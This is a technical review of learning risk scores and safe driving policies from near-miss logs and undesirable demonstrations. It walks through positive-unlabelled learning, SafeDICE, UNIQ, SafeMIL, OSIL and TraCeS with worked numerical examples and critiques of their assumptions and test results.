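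If the fleet logs a fraction $c = 0.05$ of dangerous situations, an output of 0.04 means a risk of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Among 1,000 situations with this output, 800 are dangerous, and the fleet logs 40 of them. But if $c$ is 0.10, the same output means a risk of 0.4. Then 400 of the 1,000 situations are dangerous and the fleet still logs 40, so the log for these situations looks the same in both cases.

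| Situation | Classifier output | Risk if $c$ = 0.05 | Risk if $c$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

An error in $c$ changes the estimated probabilities for the three situations but not their ranking. A risk threshold of 0.60 would veto A if engineers believe $c$ is 0.05 but allow it if they believe $c$ is 0.10. Setting the threshold directly from the scores of held-out near-misses avoids this problem because it requires only the ranking.

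Elkan and Noto also show how to use the unlogged situations for a second round of training. Of the 1,000 situations with an output of 0.04, 960 are unlogged, and if $c$ is 0.05, 760 of these are dangerous. Each of the 960 enters the training set twice, once as dangerous with a weight of 760/960 = 0.79 and once as safe with a weight of 0.21.

### Estimating p and c

In a single pool, the logged share equals $c \times p$, so engineers need to estimate only one of $c$ and $p$. If the fleet has logged 5 of 10,000 situations and $c$ is 0.05, then $p$ = 0.0005/0.05 = 1%.

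Elkan and Noto recommend estimating $c$ by averaging the classifier's output over logged cases held back from training. They tested this on 1,500 artificial data points with 20% of the positive ones labelled, so the true value of $c$ was 0.2. Averaging over just 20 held-back examples gave an estimate of 0.1928.

This estimate of $c$ is correct only if the recorded features leave no doubt that the logged situations were dangerous. Being 30 m from a standing van at 20 m/s is much more dangerous with a distracted driver than with an attentive one, and the log may not record the driver's attention. In general, the average output over the logged situations equals $c$ times their average risk given the recorded features. If that risk averages only 0.5, $c$ is estimated at 0.025 instead of 0.05, and every computed risk is twice as high as it should be. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data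 under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls the common assumption that the two classes are separable very strong.

Elkan and Noto mention another estimate, the highest output in the held-back data. This requires only that some situation is certain to be dangerous, but it depends on a single case, so they prefer the average.

People can also estimate $p$ by reviewing a random sample of the pool. If 1% of situations are dangerous, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 dangerous ones, enough to estimate $p$ to within a factor of about 1.6. If the share is 0.03%, like the share of difficult miles that Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's logs, a sample of that size would more often than not contain none.

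Expert guesses take less work. In Elkan and Noto's main experiment, on protein records, domain knowledge suggested that perhaps 10% of the unlabelled records belonged to the labelled class. A manual search found 348 out of 4,906, or 7%. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) sets $p$ by hand and reports that the results are not sensitive to it. It uses the score to guide which behaviour to copy when imitating experts, so the score need not be an accurate probability. A veto at a fixed risk of 0.60 requires a more accurate score.

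### One pool or two data sets

Elkan and Noto's result applies when the near-misses and the unlabelled driving come from the same pool, but they often come from different sources. Engineers might, for example, combine near-crashes from SHRP2 with ordinary driving from their own test cars. The ratio of near-misses to unlabelled situations then reflects only how much of each data set they chose to use.

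A classifier trained to distinguish near-misses from unlabelled driving estimates a density ratio, which is how much more common a situation is in the near-misses than in the unlabelled driving. Suppose a situation makes up 8% of the near-misses and 0.1% of the unlabelled driving, a ratio of 80. If the two data sets are the same size, the classifier's output is 80/81 = 0.99. With a hundred times as much unlabelled driving, the odds fall from 80:1 to 0.8:1 and the output falls to 0.44, although the situation is just as dangerous.

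By Bayes' rule, the risk is the ratio times $p$. If $p$ is 1%, a ratio of 80 means a risk of 0.8, and if $p$ is 0.5%, it means 0.4. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that the two data sets alone cannot identify $p$. However, the data do give an upper limit on $p$, because a risk cannot exceed 1. If the ratio is 80 anywhere in the data, $p$ can be at most 1/80, or 1.25%. Kiryo and colleagues refer to methods that estimate $p$ from two such data sets, but these need an extra assumption. One such assumption is that some situations are always dangerous, in which case the highest ratio equals $1/p$.

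The share of near-misses in a data set can be far from their share on the road. *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (2018) describes more than 60,000 videos selected from over 100 taxis, of which more than 5,000 (about 8%) showed near-misses. The resulting collection was 74% near-misses, with 4,594 near-miss videos and 1,650 background videos. Neither percentage can be used as $p$ for ordinary driving.

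Some methods need only the ratio. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains a driving policy to avoid undesirable demonstrations, and uses the ratio to weight unlabelled examples by how undesirable they look. It trains two networks, whose outputs tend towards 80/81 and 1/81 in the example above, and divides the first output by the second. In theory, the result does not depend on the quality of the unlabelled data, but on a simulated task with a small car, the learned policy's cost was 15.4, 31.0 or 53.1, depending on the mixture of safe and undesirable drives in the pool.

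Mixing up the two settings also causes errors. Kiryo and colleagues' formula assumes that the unlabelled pool is a fair sample of all driving. If engineers remove the logged near-misses from a single pool, the share of dangerous situations in the remainder drops to

$$\frac{(1-c)\,p}{1-cp}$$

according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. With $p$ = 1% and $c$ = 0.05, the share falls only to 0.95%, which hardly matters. If the fleet logs half of all dangerous situations, it falls to 0.50%, and the formula subtracts about twice as much as it should.

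The remedy is to put the labelled examples back into the pool when computing its average penalty. In Wang and colleagues' tests on small photographs, this raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 82.0% to 85.5%. They compared 17 algorithms, and none was best on every data set and measure. Some early, simple methods did well.

Wang and colleagues also show how engineers can compare two models without knowing $p$ or $c$. They pair each held-back near-miss with each unlabelled situation and count how often the near-miss has the higher score. With $p$ = 1%, a model that ranks near-misses above truly safe situations 95% of the time gets 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 94.6%, because a near-miss outranks another dangerous situation half the time on average. The same formula applies to every model, so the model that best separates near-misses from safe situations still gets the highest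 result.

A model can rank examples well and still have a poor threshold. When Wang and colleagues used this count instead of estimated accuracy to choose between versions of one algorithm, the ranking score rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, but accuracy at the model's own threshold fell from 84.9% to 65.7%.

### When logging depends on the kind of danger

All these methods assume that the labelled near-misses are a fair sample of the dangerous situations. Elkan and Noto assume that every dangerous situation has the same chance $c$ of being logged, which they call "selected completely at random". *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that most data of this kind violate this assumption, for example because people label the easier or more obvious cases.

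Near-miss logs clearly violate this assumption, because their triggers tend to miss drivers who never react. The taxi videos have the same bias, because the researchers defined a near-miss as an accident that a driver avoided by braking or steering. They also graded events by time to collision and kept only those below 0.5 s or above 2.0 s, to separate high risk clearly from low. A car approaching the van at 20 m/s from 30 m away has a time to collision of 1.5 s, so it would be excluded.

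An uneven logging rate can reverse the ranking. Suppose the fleet logs 10% of dangerous situations that end in hard braking, but 1% of those in which the car drifts towards a cyclist and nobody reacts:

| Situation | True risk | Logging rate | Classifier output | Risk computed with $c$ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing fast on the car ahead | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| Drifting towards a cyclist | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

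The more dangerous situation gets a much lower score, and no single value of $c$ can fix this. With a threshold of 0.60, the car could not close in on the vehicle ahead but could drift towards the cyclist. Kiryo and colleagues' formula fails for the same reason, since it subtracts the wrong mix of dangerous situations from the pool. How such gaps affect the threshold also depends on which near-misses the calibration set lacks.

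The assumption can fail in some ways without changing the ranking. If the chance of logging depends only on the risk and never falls as the risk rises, the product of the two still ranks riskier situations first. A fleet that logs the most obvious dangers most often may therefore still get a usable ranking. The ranking becomes less reliable when serious dangers are hard for the triggers to detect.

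Bekker and Davis propose a weaker assumption, that the chance of logging is constant among dangerous situations that share certain attributes. In the example, engineers would estimate one rate for conflicts with hard braking and another for those without. Dividing the classifier's output for each type by the rate for that type gives 0.050/0.10 = 0.5 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, which are the true risks. This looks like the most promising approach for driving, because the type of conflict is often known. However, it requires an estimate of $c$ for every type, and the types that fleets rarely log have the fewest examples to estimate it from. If the fleet never logs a type at all, the classifier's output for it is zero, and dividing by a rate cannot recover the risk.

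The methods so far also assume that each labelled example is a single situation. A label on a whole drive doesn't identify which moments were dangerous. Burnwal and colleagues handle this by assuming only that unlabelled drives are less risky on average than those labelled bad.

### Safe laps and unlabelled crashes

Sometimes only the safe examples are labelled. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) train a car to race in a simulator. The car's state consists of its speeds, turning rate, heading and position on the track. They define a state as safe if some sequence of controls takes the car from it to the finish without breaking a constraint, for example by leaving the track. Every state in a successful lap is therefore safe, because the controls used in the rest of the lap are such a sequence.

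A failed lap is harder to label. If a car enters a bend too fast and hits the wall, the last states were beyond saving, but most of the lap may have been fine. Cao and colleagues therefore treat all states from failed laps as unlabelled and sort them automatically:

1. For each state in a failed lap, the program collects the states from successful laps that lie within a radius $\rho$ of it.
2. If the state lies inside the convex hull of these neighbours, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, the program drops it as probably safe.
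3. The program labels the remaining states unsafe and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the safe ones.

Suppose successful laps entered a bend at 18, 20 and 22 m/s, in otherwise identical states. If a failed lap entered at 21 m/s, the program drops that state because its speed is within the successful range. The program labels the state "unsafe" if the failed lap entered at 26 m/s, but this may be wrong, because a better driver might have made the bend at that speed.

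The sorting also fails where the safe region has a gap. If cars can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the path straight into the obstacle lies between two safe paths, and the program would drop it as probably safe. The radius $\rho$ limits this error. Cao and colleagues prove that a dropped state lies at most $\rho$ outside the safe region, and that it lies inside if the region is convex within that radius. But if $\rho$ is too small, a state has too few neighbours, and the program labels safe states unsafe. They recommend shrinking $\rho$ as successful laps accumulate.

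The classifier then adds a penalty during training for actions that lead to states it classifies as unsafe. In the hardest test, the car had only a camera image and its own speeds and turning rate. It completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 rounds of training, while a car trained by plain imitation never completed more than 10. Its lap time was 5.7 s, against 4.8 s for the expert it imitated. Cao and colleagues judged the method by laps completed and lap times, so the results do not include a miss rate for the classifier. The classifier does not block any actions while the car is racing, because only the trained policy runs then. Cao and colleagues expect performance to drop in the real world.

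For a veto, labelled safe laps lead to better errors in unfamiliar situations than labelled near-misses do. When near-misses are labelled, a danger that the fleet has never logged looks safe. Labelling safe laps makes the car too cautious instead, because a state that appears in a failed lap is labelled unsafe if it is far from every successful lap.

Reliable safe labels are harder to obtain on public roads, though. The walls of a racetrack do not move, so a successful lap proves that its states were safe for any later lap too. A trip through a city may end without a crash because other people made room. If the car in the van example changes lanes in front of a motorcyclist who brakes just in time, this labelling scheme would count the lane change as safe because the trip ended without a crash.

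## How does a label on a whole drive become a risk score for each moment?

Many negative examples are whole drives, but a veto needs a score for each moment. At ten recorded moments per second, the forty-minute drive with one red light run in the middle contains 24,000 moments. If running the light takes five seconds, 50 of them are dangerous, or about 0.2%. Researchers call the task of finding the dangerous moments credit assignment.

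The simplest method is to copy the drive's label to every moment, which makes 99.8% of the labels wrong. A classifier trained on these labels can still identify risky moments, because the unlabelled drives contain the same ordinary moments as the undesirable ones. Suppose every undesirable drive runs a red light, and 5% of the unlabelled drives do so in the same way. Red-light moments are then 20 times as common in the undesirable drives as in the unlabelled ones, while ordinary moments are almost equally common in both. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of moments from the two groups, it gives running the red light a score of 20/21 = 0.95 and ordinary driving a score of 0.50, without anyone having labelled the red-light moments individually.

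The classifier detects whatever is more common in the undesirable drives than in the unlabelled ones. If the fleet recorded most of its red-light drives at night, darkness would raise the score too. Any method that only compares undesirable drives with unlabelled ones has this weakness.

### Subtracting the undesirable drives

When Hoang and colleagues developed UNIQ in 2024, they knew of only one earlier method that directly addressed this problem. This was SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023. SafeDICE starts with the classifier described above. If its output for a moment is $c$, SafeDICE computes the following quantity, according to Burnwal and colleagues:

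$$r = \log\frac{1-(1+\alpha)\,c}{(1-\alpha)(1-c)} = \log\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\,\rho_N}{(1-\alpha)\,\rho_U}$$

Here $\rho_N$ and $\rho_U$ are how often the moment occurs in the undesirable and the unlabelled drives, and the right-hand form follows from $c = \rho_N/(\rho_N+\rho_U)$. If $\alpha$ is the share of undesirable drives among the unlabelled ones, the numerator is what remains of the unlabelled drives after subtracting the undesirable ones. Kiryo and colleagues' loss for unlabelled data uses the same subtraction.

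In the red-light example, $\alpha$ is 5%. The fraction inside the logarithm is (1 − 0.05 × 20)/0.95 = 0 for the red light and almost exactly 1 for ordinary driving. A policy that copies the unlabelled drives, with each moment weighted by this fraction, will not copy the red-light moments. If engineers set $\alpha$ to 2.5%, the weight of the red light rises to 0.51, and the policy copies about half of the red-light running. If they set it to 10%, the fraction is negative and has no logarithm.

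SafeDICE then adjusts the weights so that they describe drives a car could make. As *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) explains, methods in this family require that a policy be in a situation only as often as it starts there or arrives there from another. If the policy never enters a junction on red, it is also never in the middle of that junction with cross traffic approaching. The adjustment therefore lowers the weights of those later moments too, which spreads the blame along the drive.

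Burnwal and colleagues object that SafeDICE assumes every unlabelled drive is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. In most of their tests, SafeDICE performed about the same as plain imitation of the unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues object instead that the driving left over after the subtraction may not be worth copying.

UNIQ therefore moves the policy away from the undesirable drives, without treating the remainder as a target. It learns a reward $r$ for each moment together with a policy $\pi$:

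$$\min_{\pi,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r)$$

The reward should be low for behaviour in the undesirable drives and high for the policy's behaviour. $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and $\psi$ keeps the rewards from becoming extreme. Hoang and colleagues prove that solving this problem maximises a statistical distance between the policy's behaviour and the undesirable behaviour. Ordinary cruising appears in both averages and cancels out if the policy cruises as often as the undesirable drives do.

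However, any difference increases the distance, even one unrelated to safety. For example, a parked car is very different from a car that runs red lights. UNIQ limits this effect by choosing among actions that occur in the unlabelled data, but it may still contribute to the results below. These results come from simulated robots that must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, trained on the easiest of three mixtures of safe and undesirable runs. The return is the total reward, and a lower cost is safer.

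| Task | Plain imitation: return / cost | SafeDICE: return / cost | UNIQ: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 |
| Car robot, goals | 32.0 / 43.4 | 29.8 / 36.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 |
| Point robot, buttons | 25.9 / 92.9 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 |
| Car robot, buttons | 14.1 / 132.3 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 |

UNIQ has the lowest cost throughout. For the car robot that presses buttons, it reduces the cost by 73% compared with plain imitation, but it also reduces the return by 84%. Hoang and colleagues explain that once the policy avoids the undesirable actions, it has no high-return options left. They also acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions, and leave extracting them to future work.

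### Labels that show when a drive went wrong

Another approach is to collect more informative labels. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) assumes that someone can judge whether a drive has been acceptable so far, and that a drive that has become unacceptable stays that way. If a drive is acceptable up to moment 20 but not up to moment 40, it must have become unacceptable between moments 21 and 40.

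TraCeS trains a network to predict the probability that a drive is still acceptable, as a product with one factor per moment:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_t, \qquad 0 \le P_t \le 1$$

A factor near 1 means the moment did little to make the drive unacceptable. If four moments have factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99, the probability that the drive is acceptable is their product, 0.096, and nearly all of the drop comes from the third moment. Each moment's risk score is $-\ln P_t$, so the four scores are 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.01. Training compares only the product with the drive's label. A moment that is also common in acceptable drives tends to get a factor near 1, because a low factor would make the predictions for those drives wrong.

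Because these costs can be summed, they fit the average-cost limit from the constrained Markov decision process. To make at least 90% of drives acceptable, TraCeS requires an average total cost of at most $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. This is stricter than the original goal, so if the predicted probabilities are right, meeting the limit ensures that the goal is met. For example, suppose 95 drives in 100 are certain to be acceptable and the other five each have a 1% probability of being acceptable. The average probability is about 95%, which meets the goal, but the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, which exceeds the limit.

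Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, in which a run became unacceptable when its accumulated violations exceeded a hidden limit of 25. On the eight tasks in their main comparison, the average violations stayed below that limit. But TraCeS needed more labels than a log of undesirable drives contains. It received a label every 20 steps in some tasks and every 5 in others, and the policy generated new runs for labelling as it trained. Each task used 2,749 to 5,830 labelled runs on average. Some of the labels also have to be "acceptable", which near-miss logs don't provide.

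The learned costs are also difficult to use for a veto. They usually peaked near the moment when the total crossed the limit, so if a drive contains 26 equally bad violations, the last one may receive most of the cost. The costs also depend on the drive's history, so the same manoeuvre can score differently after a careful start than after a reckless one. That makes sense for judging a whole drive, but running a red light is just as dangerous for cross traffic in both cases.

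### Comparing segments in pairs

OSIL needs no "acceptable" labels and no timing. Burnwal and colleagues cut all the drives into segments of five moments. A network gives each moment a cost $\tilde c$ between 0 and 1, and the total cost of a segment $\tau$ is

$$C(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde c(s_t,a_t)$$

with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 0.99. The algorithm then compares a segment from an undesirable drive, with cost $C_N$, with one from an unlabelled drive, with cost $C_U$. The probability that the undesirable segment is the worse of the two, and the loss for the pair, are

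$$p=\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}}, \qquad \text{loss}=-\ln p$$

If the summed costs are 3 and 1, $p$ = 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the costs are reversed, $p$ is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training adjusts them more strongly.

The network must give identical moments the same cost in either segment. If both segments contain the same amount of ordinary cruising, raising its cost raises both sums equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Leaving aside the discount, training raises the cost of each kind of moment in proportion to how many more times it occurs in the undesirable segment than in the unlabelled one. It lowers the cost of moments that occur more often in the unlabelled segment. Over many pairs, the cost of running the red light rises, while the increases and decreases for cruising largely cancel.

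The method depends on having many pairs. In the forty-minute drive, only about one segment in 440 includes the red light, so nearly all the pairs compare two harmless segments. The loss still treats one of them as worse. Burnwal and colleagues accept that individual pairs can be wrong, and rely on undesirable drives having higher costs on average.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, averages costs before the comparison. It uses multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of examples instead of single examples. Each bag contains $K$ whole drives or segments, all from the undesirable set or all from the unlabelled set. This differs from treating one drive as a bag of moments, at least one of which is dangerous. A bag's score is the average of the summed costs of its drives or segments, and the pairwise loss compares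 the scores of two bags.

If a fraction $q$ of the unlabelled drives is acceptable, a bag of $K$ such drives contains at least one acceptable drive with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

With $q$ = 0.5, the chance of including at least one desirable drive is 50% for single drives and 99.6% for bags of eight. A bag of undesirable drives contains no desirable drives, so if all undesirable drives have about the same cost, the undesirable bag should have the higher cost in almost every comparison.

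The argument is weaker when the bags contain short segments, as they do in SafeMIL's experiments. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that segments from undesirable drives can be harmless, and use bags of 128 segments to average this out. In the red-light example, only about 25% of bags of 128 five-moment segments would include part of the red light, so about 75% of the bags labeled "undesirable" would contain nothing dangerous.

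OSIL goes back to single pairs and adds a contrastive loss. Before computing a cost, the network turns each moment $t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, scaled to length 1. For two moments $t$ and $t'$ in the same segment, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(z_t\cdot z_k/\eta)}$$

where $k$ runs over the moments of all the segments in the training batch. The loss is small when $z_t$ is much more similar to $z_{t'}$ than to moments from other segments. With OSIL's setting of $\eta$ = 0.1, a moment with a similarity of 0.9 counts $e^4$ ≈ 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5.

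OSIL computes the cost from $z_t$ with a linear model, so moments close together in time tend to get similar costs. This spreads some of the red light's cost to the approach, where a driver could still have braked, but it also makes the exact moment of danger harder to identify. When Burnwal and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, the learned policies became less safe on every task except one.

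### From costs to a driving policy

A cost for the present moment is not enough to choose an action, because an action can be harmless now and lead to danger later. OSIL therefore trains a second network to estimate the cost-to-go $Q(s,a)$, the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It adjusts this estimate towards

$$\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

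where $s'$ is the next state in the recorded drive. If holding the speed costs 0.1 now and leads to a state with a cost-to-go of 0.9, the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Cost-to-go is closer to what a veto needs, but it depends on what the policy does next. Holding speed for a tenth of a second, 50 m from the van, has a low cost-to-go if the policy would then brake firmly. To evaluate a plan that holds speed for three seconds, a planner would have to add up the costs over the whole manoeuvre.

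The last step trains the policy by imitation, with a penalty on the cost-to-go at the start of each drive:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The imitation term falls as the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions, and it stands in for the missing reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour in every situation performs almost as well as that behaviour, so imitation can replace the reward if the task is done well in the unlabelled drives. In practice, they keep the policy close only on average. They consider large deviations acceptable in rarely visited situations, because the policy is unlikely to reach them. This is less reassuring for driving, because near-misses happen in such situations.

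The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. It is 2.7 times its base value when the cost-to-go of the policy's starting actions is 1 higher than that of the recorded actions, and 0.37 times when it is 1 lower. Burnwal and colleagues start from a problem that limits the expected cost to $b$, but $b$ does not appear in the final loss. A standard solver would keep increasing $\lambda$ until the cost fell below $b$. OSIL sets $\lambda$ only by comparing the policy's actions with the recorded ones, so training can end with a policy whose cost is above the intended limit.

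SafeMIL imitates whole unlabelled drives and doesn't use a cost-to-go. It weights each drive by $e^{-C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $C(\tau)$ is the drive's summed cost. With $\beta$ = 0.5, a drive gets about 14% of the weight of one whose summed cost is lower by 1.

### What the tests found

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. In three, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot circles an area, visits goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. The undesirable set for each task contained 50 runs, drawn at random from those with high reward and a cost in the top 30%. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

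The OSIL paper reports that, averaged over the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best of the other methods. It measures safety on a scale where zero is the cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Ratios on this scale are sensitive to the reference policy's cost, and the SafeMIL results show this more clearly. On the four-legged robot task, SafeMIL's cost was 0.86 above the reference, against 25.68 for the next best method, a ratio of 30. If the reference policy had cost one unit less, the ratio would have been 14, with no change in either method.

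Averaging over bags does not always help. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times for SafeMIL, but it did worse than the best alternative on two of the six tasks. In the circling task, its cost was 39.2 above the reference, versus 4.8 for a method that compares single pairs without bags.

In a test on the circling task only, OSIL's performance fell gradually as the undesirable set shrank from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5, but it stayed ahead of the other methods at every size. Burnwal and colleagues attribute the decline to small sets missing some kinds of undesirable behaviour. The learned costs reproduced the true total cost of a run well on three of the six tasks and only partly on the other three.

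No method learned a safe policy when Burnwal and colleagues used undesirable runs that had low reward as well as high cost, in tests on two tasks with unlabelled runs of every quality. They point out that a robot can earn a low reward in many ways, such as standing still or going round in circles, and a small set of examples cannot cover them all. Driving logs could easily create the same problem, because safety drivers take over when a car is about to hit something, but also when it is stuck behind a parked lorry. Engineers who use OSIL should probably separate these cases first.

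The walking task also differs from driving in how often violations occur. Its undesirable runs had an average cost of 616, against 125 for the unlabelled ones. In Low and colleagues' version of this task, each violating step adds 1 to the cost and a run lasts 1,000 steps. If the same holds here, the robot was breaking the speed limit 62% of the time in the undesirable runs. A random five-moment segment would then usually contain a violation, compared with one in 440 segments of the red-light drive. These results therefore provide little evidence that the method can find a single bad moment in a long drive.

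Nor do any of the four papers test their method on a driving task:

| Method | Tests | Role of driving |
|---|---|---|
| UNIQ | Point and car robots in a simulator, two running robots | Motivation: faulty behaviour in data from users' cars |
| SafeMIL | Three speed-limited robots, three navigation tasks | Motivation: running red lights, driving too close to others |
| OSIL | The same six tasks | Motivation: running red lights |
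| TraCeS | 12 robot tasks, some with car-shaped robots | Illustration: leaving the lane to avoid a pothole or an animal |

The car-shaped robots circle an area, drive down a corridor or look for goals. They don't have to deal with traffic or traffic lights.

### A score without a zero

OSIL's pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two sums. Ignoring the discount, suppose each of the five moments in an undesirable segment has a risk score of 0.6 and each of the five in an unlabelled segment has a score of 0.2, so the sums are 3 and 1. Adding 0.2 to every score raises the sums to 4 and 2 but leaves the probability at 0.88 and the loss at 0.13. But with a threshold of 0.7, the system would allow the moments in the undesirable segment before the change and forbid them after it.

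The learned cost therefore has no natural zero. A cost of 0.2 could mean slight danger or none, and training doesn't determine which. Keeping costs between 0 and 1 limits how far they can shift, but prevents a shift only if they already fill the whole range. Seo and colleagues describe the wider problem of recovering a cost from demonstrations as ill-posed, because many costs fit the same data.

Adding a constant to the cost of every moment doesn't change OSIL's policy if all drives have the same length. The constant raises the cost-to-go of every action equally, and both the penalty and its weight depend only on differences. The constant does matter if a crash ends the drive. Suppose ordinary driving has a cost of 0.1 per moment. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, driving on indefinitely has a cost-to-go of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A crash that has a cost of 1 and ends the drive has a cost-to-go of only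 1, so crashing is rated as safer than driving on. If ordinary driving has a cost of 0, the crash correctly has the higher cost-to-go. Engineers who know about this problem can avoid it by continuing to assign a cost after the crash.

Low and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a simple method they built to compare with TraCeS. The method learned a cost for each moment and a limit on the total cost, and adding the same amount to both the total and the limit did not change its predictions. They suggest this ambiguity may have contributed to the method's erratic results. On one task, its average cost was 284, while the true limit was 25.

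Labels for acceptable driving can provide a zero point for the risk score. In TraCeS, a moment with a factor of 1 has a cost of exactly 0, meaning it did nothing to make the drive unacceptable. DexDICE learns from drives that follow safety rules and drives that perform well but may break them. Seo and colleagues describe its constraint as equivalent to a cost that is zero for every action in every situation that the safe drives cover, and positive everywhere else.

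Without such labels, engineers can still set the threshold from the scores of held-back near-misses. They have to reset it after each round of training, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so 0.7 may mean something different in the new model. The held-back cases also need time stamps. Without them, engineers have to choose which moment's score represents the whole drive. Using the highest score could set the threshold too high to catch the moment when the car runs the light, because a forty-minute drive has 24,000 scores and some may be high by accident.

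## Do negative examples make driving systems safer than normal driving data alone?

Fleets record ordinary driving all day, but near-misses take effort to find and label. To see whether negative examples are worth that effort, engineers can train or run the same system with and without them. Three recent studies include this comparison. In two of them, negative examples raised a planner's overall score by between half a point and about two points out of 100. In the third, they made a system better at recognising reasonable manoeuvres but worse at recognising unsafe ones. Other researchers leave out negative examples, learn what normal driving looks like, and treat any departure from it as risky.

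### Failures made by rule

In both planner studies, an automatic rule supplied the negative labels. Zhang and colleagues wanted failures that an imitator could easily confuse with good driving. Their own planner could not produce them, because eight trajectories that it generated for the same scene differed by only 0.02 m on average. They therefore searched the fixed library mentioned earlier. For each scene, their program measures how far a library trajectory is from the human driver's path, averaged over eight moments half a second apart:

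$$a = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{8}\lVert p_t - p_t^{+}\rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the car's position on the library trajectory and $p_t^{+}$ its position on the human driver's path. The program keeps trajectories with $a$ below 1.0 m, replays the recorded traffic around each one and computes its EPDMS. A trajectory that scores zero counts as a failure. During training, the program leaves out failures closer than 0.3 m and randomly samples up to 16 of the rest.

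Other road users in the replay follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a trajectory may fail by hitting a motorcyclist who would have slowed down on a real road. Zhang and colleagues also point out that distance is a poor guide to risk, because two similar paths can end very differently depending on timing and speed.

*Beyond Imitation* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents another planner, BeyondDrive. According to Zhang and colleagues, it generates failure examples with a neural network, then filters them for closeness to the human driver's path and for safety violations.

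*SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) takes its negative examples from recorded human driving. Its planner is built on a language model that also processes camera images. A moment is labeled negative if the time to collision (TTC) falls below 2.0 s at any point in the next four seconds. This rule marks about 35,000 of roughly 103,000 training samples (34%) as negative, and it seems unlikely that so much of the driving was dangerous.

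The van example shows how ordinary driving can be labelled negative. The driver who brakes at 4.2 m/s² from 50 m stops in time, but the TTC drops to 1.1 s, so the rule labels the stop negative. At 5 m/s², the TTC never falls below 2.0 s, and the rule accepts the stop. The rule therefore favours harder braking, even though both cars stop before reaching the van.

For each negative example, Tian and colleagues' program also creates a better trajectory. It keeps the car on the centreline of its lane, tries several patterns of acceleration and braking, and picks the pattern with the highest PDM score. The planner then learns from the pair. In a case like the van, where the human driver did nothing wrong, it learns to replace good human driving with the higher-scoring trajectory.

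### How the planners learn from failures

Zhang and colleagues add two terms to ordinary imitation training. The first pushes the planner's trajectory away from each failure:

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\ 0.9\,a - d)$$

where $d$ is the average distance between the planner's trajectory and the failure. If the failure is 0.8 m from the human driver's path, the penalty starts when the planner's trajectory comes within 0.72 m of the failure. At 0.5 m, it is 0.22. A trajectory that matches the human driver's path exactly gets no penalty, so this term doesn't conflict with perfect imitation.

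The second term trains the network to score how well a trajectory suits the scene in the camera image. The human driver's trajectory, with score $s^{+}$, should rank above the failures, with scores $s_k^{-}$:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{e^{s^{+}/0.1}}{e^{s^{+}/0.1}+\sum_k e^{s_k^{-}/0.1}}$$

With its sign reversed, this could serve as a risk score for manoeuvres, but a single threshold would not be reliable. Like OSIL's costs, the scores have no natural zero, and training determines only the ranking within each scene. In three example scenes from Zhang and colleagues, the matching trajectories score 1.11, 0.32 and 1.58, while all the mismatched ones score below zero. The loss does not guarantee that zero will separate good trajectories from bad ones in other scenes.

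Zhang and colleagues remove the scoring part after training. The finished planner may propose fewer bad trajectories, but it has no component to reject them. They acknowledge that their evidence "provides no formal safety guarantee", and that deployment would require independent testing and safeguards for unfamiliar situations.

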